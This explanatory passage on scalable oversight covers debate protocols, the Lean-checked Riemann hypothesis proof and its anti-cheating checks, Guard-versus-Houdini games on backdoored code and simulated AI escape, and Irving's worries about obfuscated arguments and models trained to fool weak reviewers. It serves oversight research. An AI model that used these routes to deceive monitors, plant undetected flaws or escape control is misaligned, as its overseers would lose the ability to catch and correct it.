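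In theory, debate lets a very limited judge settle extremely hard questions without requiring robustness or restarts, but it assumes that one of the two debaters argues for the right answer. Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when the overseer doesn't know whether it can trust any model. Earlier protocols by Chen, Kalai and Xi also work without an honest prover, but they require more of the verifier.

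### When a program can check every step

Computer-checked proof is the limiting case, where the author's ability makes no difference to the check. In a language such as Lean, a fairly simple program called the kernel tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. This check requires no insight into the mathematics, and the work involved depends on how long the proof is and how much computation its steps take.

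On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right.
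2. The code compiles, and dozens of people got the same exported proof from it.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly the formal statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accept the exported proof.

The computing effort was modest. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded on the day of release that all 175,187 parts of the proof compiled without errors and that an independently written checker accepted the full export in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a system from the same family as the prover operated the tools. That would be a weakness if these were the only checks, but many other people repeated the work.

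Some of the checks guard against cheating. A Lean proof can introduce new axioms, so a dishonest author could assume the result instead of proving it. Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The author could also change a definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so that the final statement looked right but meant something else. The library files matched the official copies byte for byte.

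No program can decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of one half, except the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. A formal version that didn't exclude the trivial zeros would be a different, false claim. People who know both Lean and number theory had to read the statement and compare it with the mathematics.

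They had a large advantage here because the statement was short and already in Mathlib. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. When an AI writes a new program, the specification may be long, recent and partly written by the AI itself. Even with a proof that the program meets the specification, someone would still have to check that the specification is right. Even for Django's small filter, the issue and the official test specified different behaviour.

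KIberblick also reported on 22 November that nobody yet understood the proof. The communities had verified the result without recovering the reasoning behind it. Verification is enough to know the hypothesis is true, but anyone who wanted to know why, or to use the method elsewhere, would still have to do nearly all of the inspection.

### Estimating success from games

Most work comes with neither a formal proof nor a limit on how often a check fails, so researchers have to measure the effect of a wider gap in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates this effect from games between an overseer (the Guard) and a model trying to defeat it (the Houdini).

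Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning. For a Guard rated $E_G$ and a Houdini rated $E_H$,

$$\text{chance that the Guard wins} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins 50% of the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena. They expected each curve to be flat for models too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once models play as well as possible. The table gives the results for four games, including the estimated rate of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

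| Game | The Guard's task | As general rating rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 9.4% |

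Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the other games' rates but almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time.

These rates are calculated from the fitted lines, assuming that the overseer uses the best number of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Each step has a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. The table shows this for an invented game in which one extra point of general rating adds one point to the rating in either role, and the total gap is 400 points.

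| Steps | Guard leads by 400 points at equal ability | Guard has no lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Extra steps help a little if the overseer has the advantage in the game and hurt otherwise. Nesting therefore can't fix an oversight method that already works poorly between models of equal ability.

The gap in general ability isn't always the main problem. In Wargames, the Houdini's rating hardly depends on its general ability, yet the Guard's estimated success is only 9.4% even with the best number of steps. A single step can't do better than that, so the starting Guard must be rated at least 390 points below the Houdini in that game. Most of that deficit would remain if the Houdini's general ability were lowered to the Guard's.

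In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. This is mildly encouraging, though the programs were short and people could often spot the backdoors easily.

There are several reasons not to read the percentages as forecasts for real work. The models' general ratings span only about 300 points, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers simulated single steps of oversight and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps fail independently. But if a trusted model misses a flaw in its successor, that successor may well pass the flaw on.

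The games are also much simpler than open-ended work. In Wargames, the two players send lists of planned actions to a third model, which decides what happens and whether the AI escapes. This measures how convincing a plan sounds to the third model, but an AI might be unable to carry it out. In Mafia, the overseers know that exactly one player is an enemy. Someone supervising a research project doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may never learn whether they missed something.

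The ratings show how success changes with ability when the rules fix how each side plays, but they don't directly measure effort. A Guard with ten times as much time, or with tools for running the code, might have a different curve. To find out how much extra inspection could make up for a 400-point gap, researchers would need to repeat the games at several levels of effort, much as Canale and Soulis did when they gave the same model more reasoning.

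### Can such methods work for much stronger systems?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Irving helped invent AI debate and is chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligent AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expects this problem to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

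Irving disagrees, but he also said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast, that none of the methods people now use definitely work at scale. He thinks the AI companies' mix of training for good character, scalable oversight and monitoring could succeed, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

One of his main reasons is obfuscated arguments, a problem that appeared in experiments with people at OpenAI. Two debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that a real flaw should be easy to point out.

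This is a serious problem for debate because it can defeat an honest debater who is as capable as the dishonest one. Irving expects it to threaten other forms of scalable oversight too. Rewinding doesn't obviously solve it, because an argument that fails from one hidden flaw is not a robust computation. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a verifier who checks a random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, and must still recognise the flaw.

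Irving also doubts that experiments with current models reveal much about superhuman ones. He says that models' accuracy breaks down after a few turns of adversarial argument, while people can argue for hours. If so, the finding that later speeches add little to a debate may reflect the limits of current debaters, and stronger debaters could make long exchanges either more useful or more misleading.

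Training a model against an overseer of fixed strength could also make the model's errors harder to catch. Irving compares this to training a Go program to beat one weak opponent. The program learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. A model trained to satisfy a weak reviewer could likewise get better at passing review and worse at the task, so a catch rate measured before training could greatly overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches afterwards.

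He proposes putting much more work into theory. Researchers can write down a mathematical model of a system far more capable than its overseer and try to prove which oversight methods work in it. AI can speed this up because a computer can check the proofs. But the same limitation applies as with the Riemann hypothesis, since people still have to judge whether the mathematical model resembles the systems they are worried about.

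When a claim has the right structure, a weak verifier can check a far stronger prover without much extra effort, so a wide gap in ability doesn't make oversight impossible in principle. But the guarantees rely on conditions that much valuable work doesn't meet, and nobody has shown how to make a research plan or a company's strategy meet them.

Yudkowsky's claim is also about institutions, and on this point Irving's hopes depend on difficult coordination. Irving thinks the training methods that turn out to be safe may be slower and more expensive, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies would struggle to adopt them during a race. He would like AI development to slow down now and believes agreement among fewer than ten people could achieve this, but he isn't sure the political will exists.
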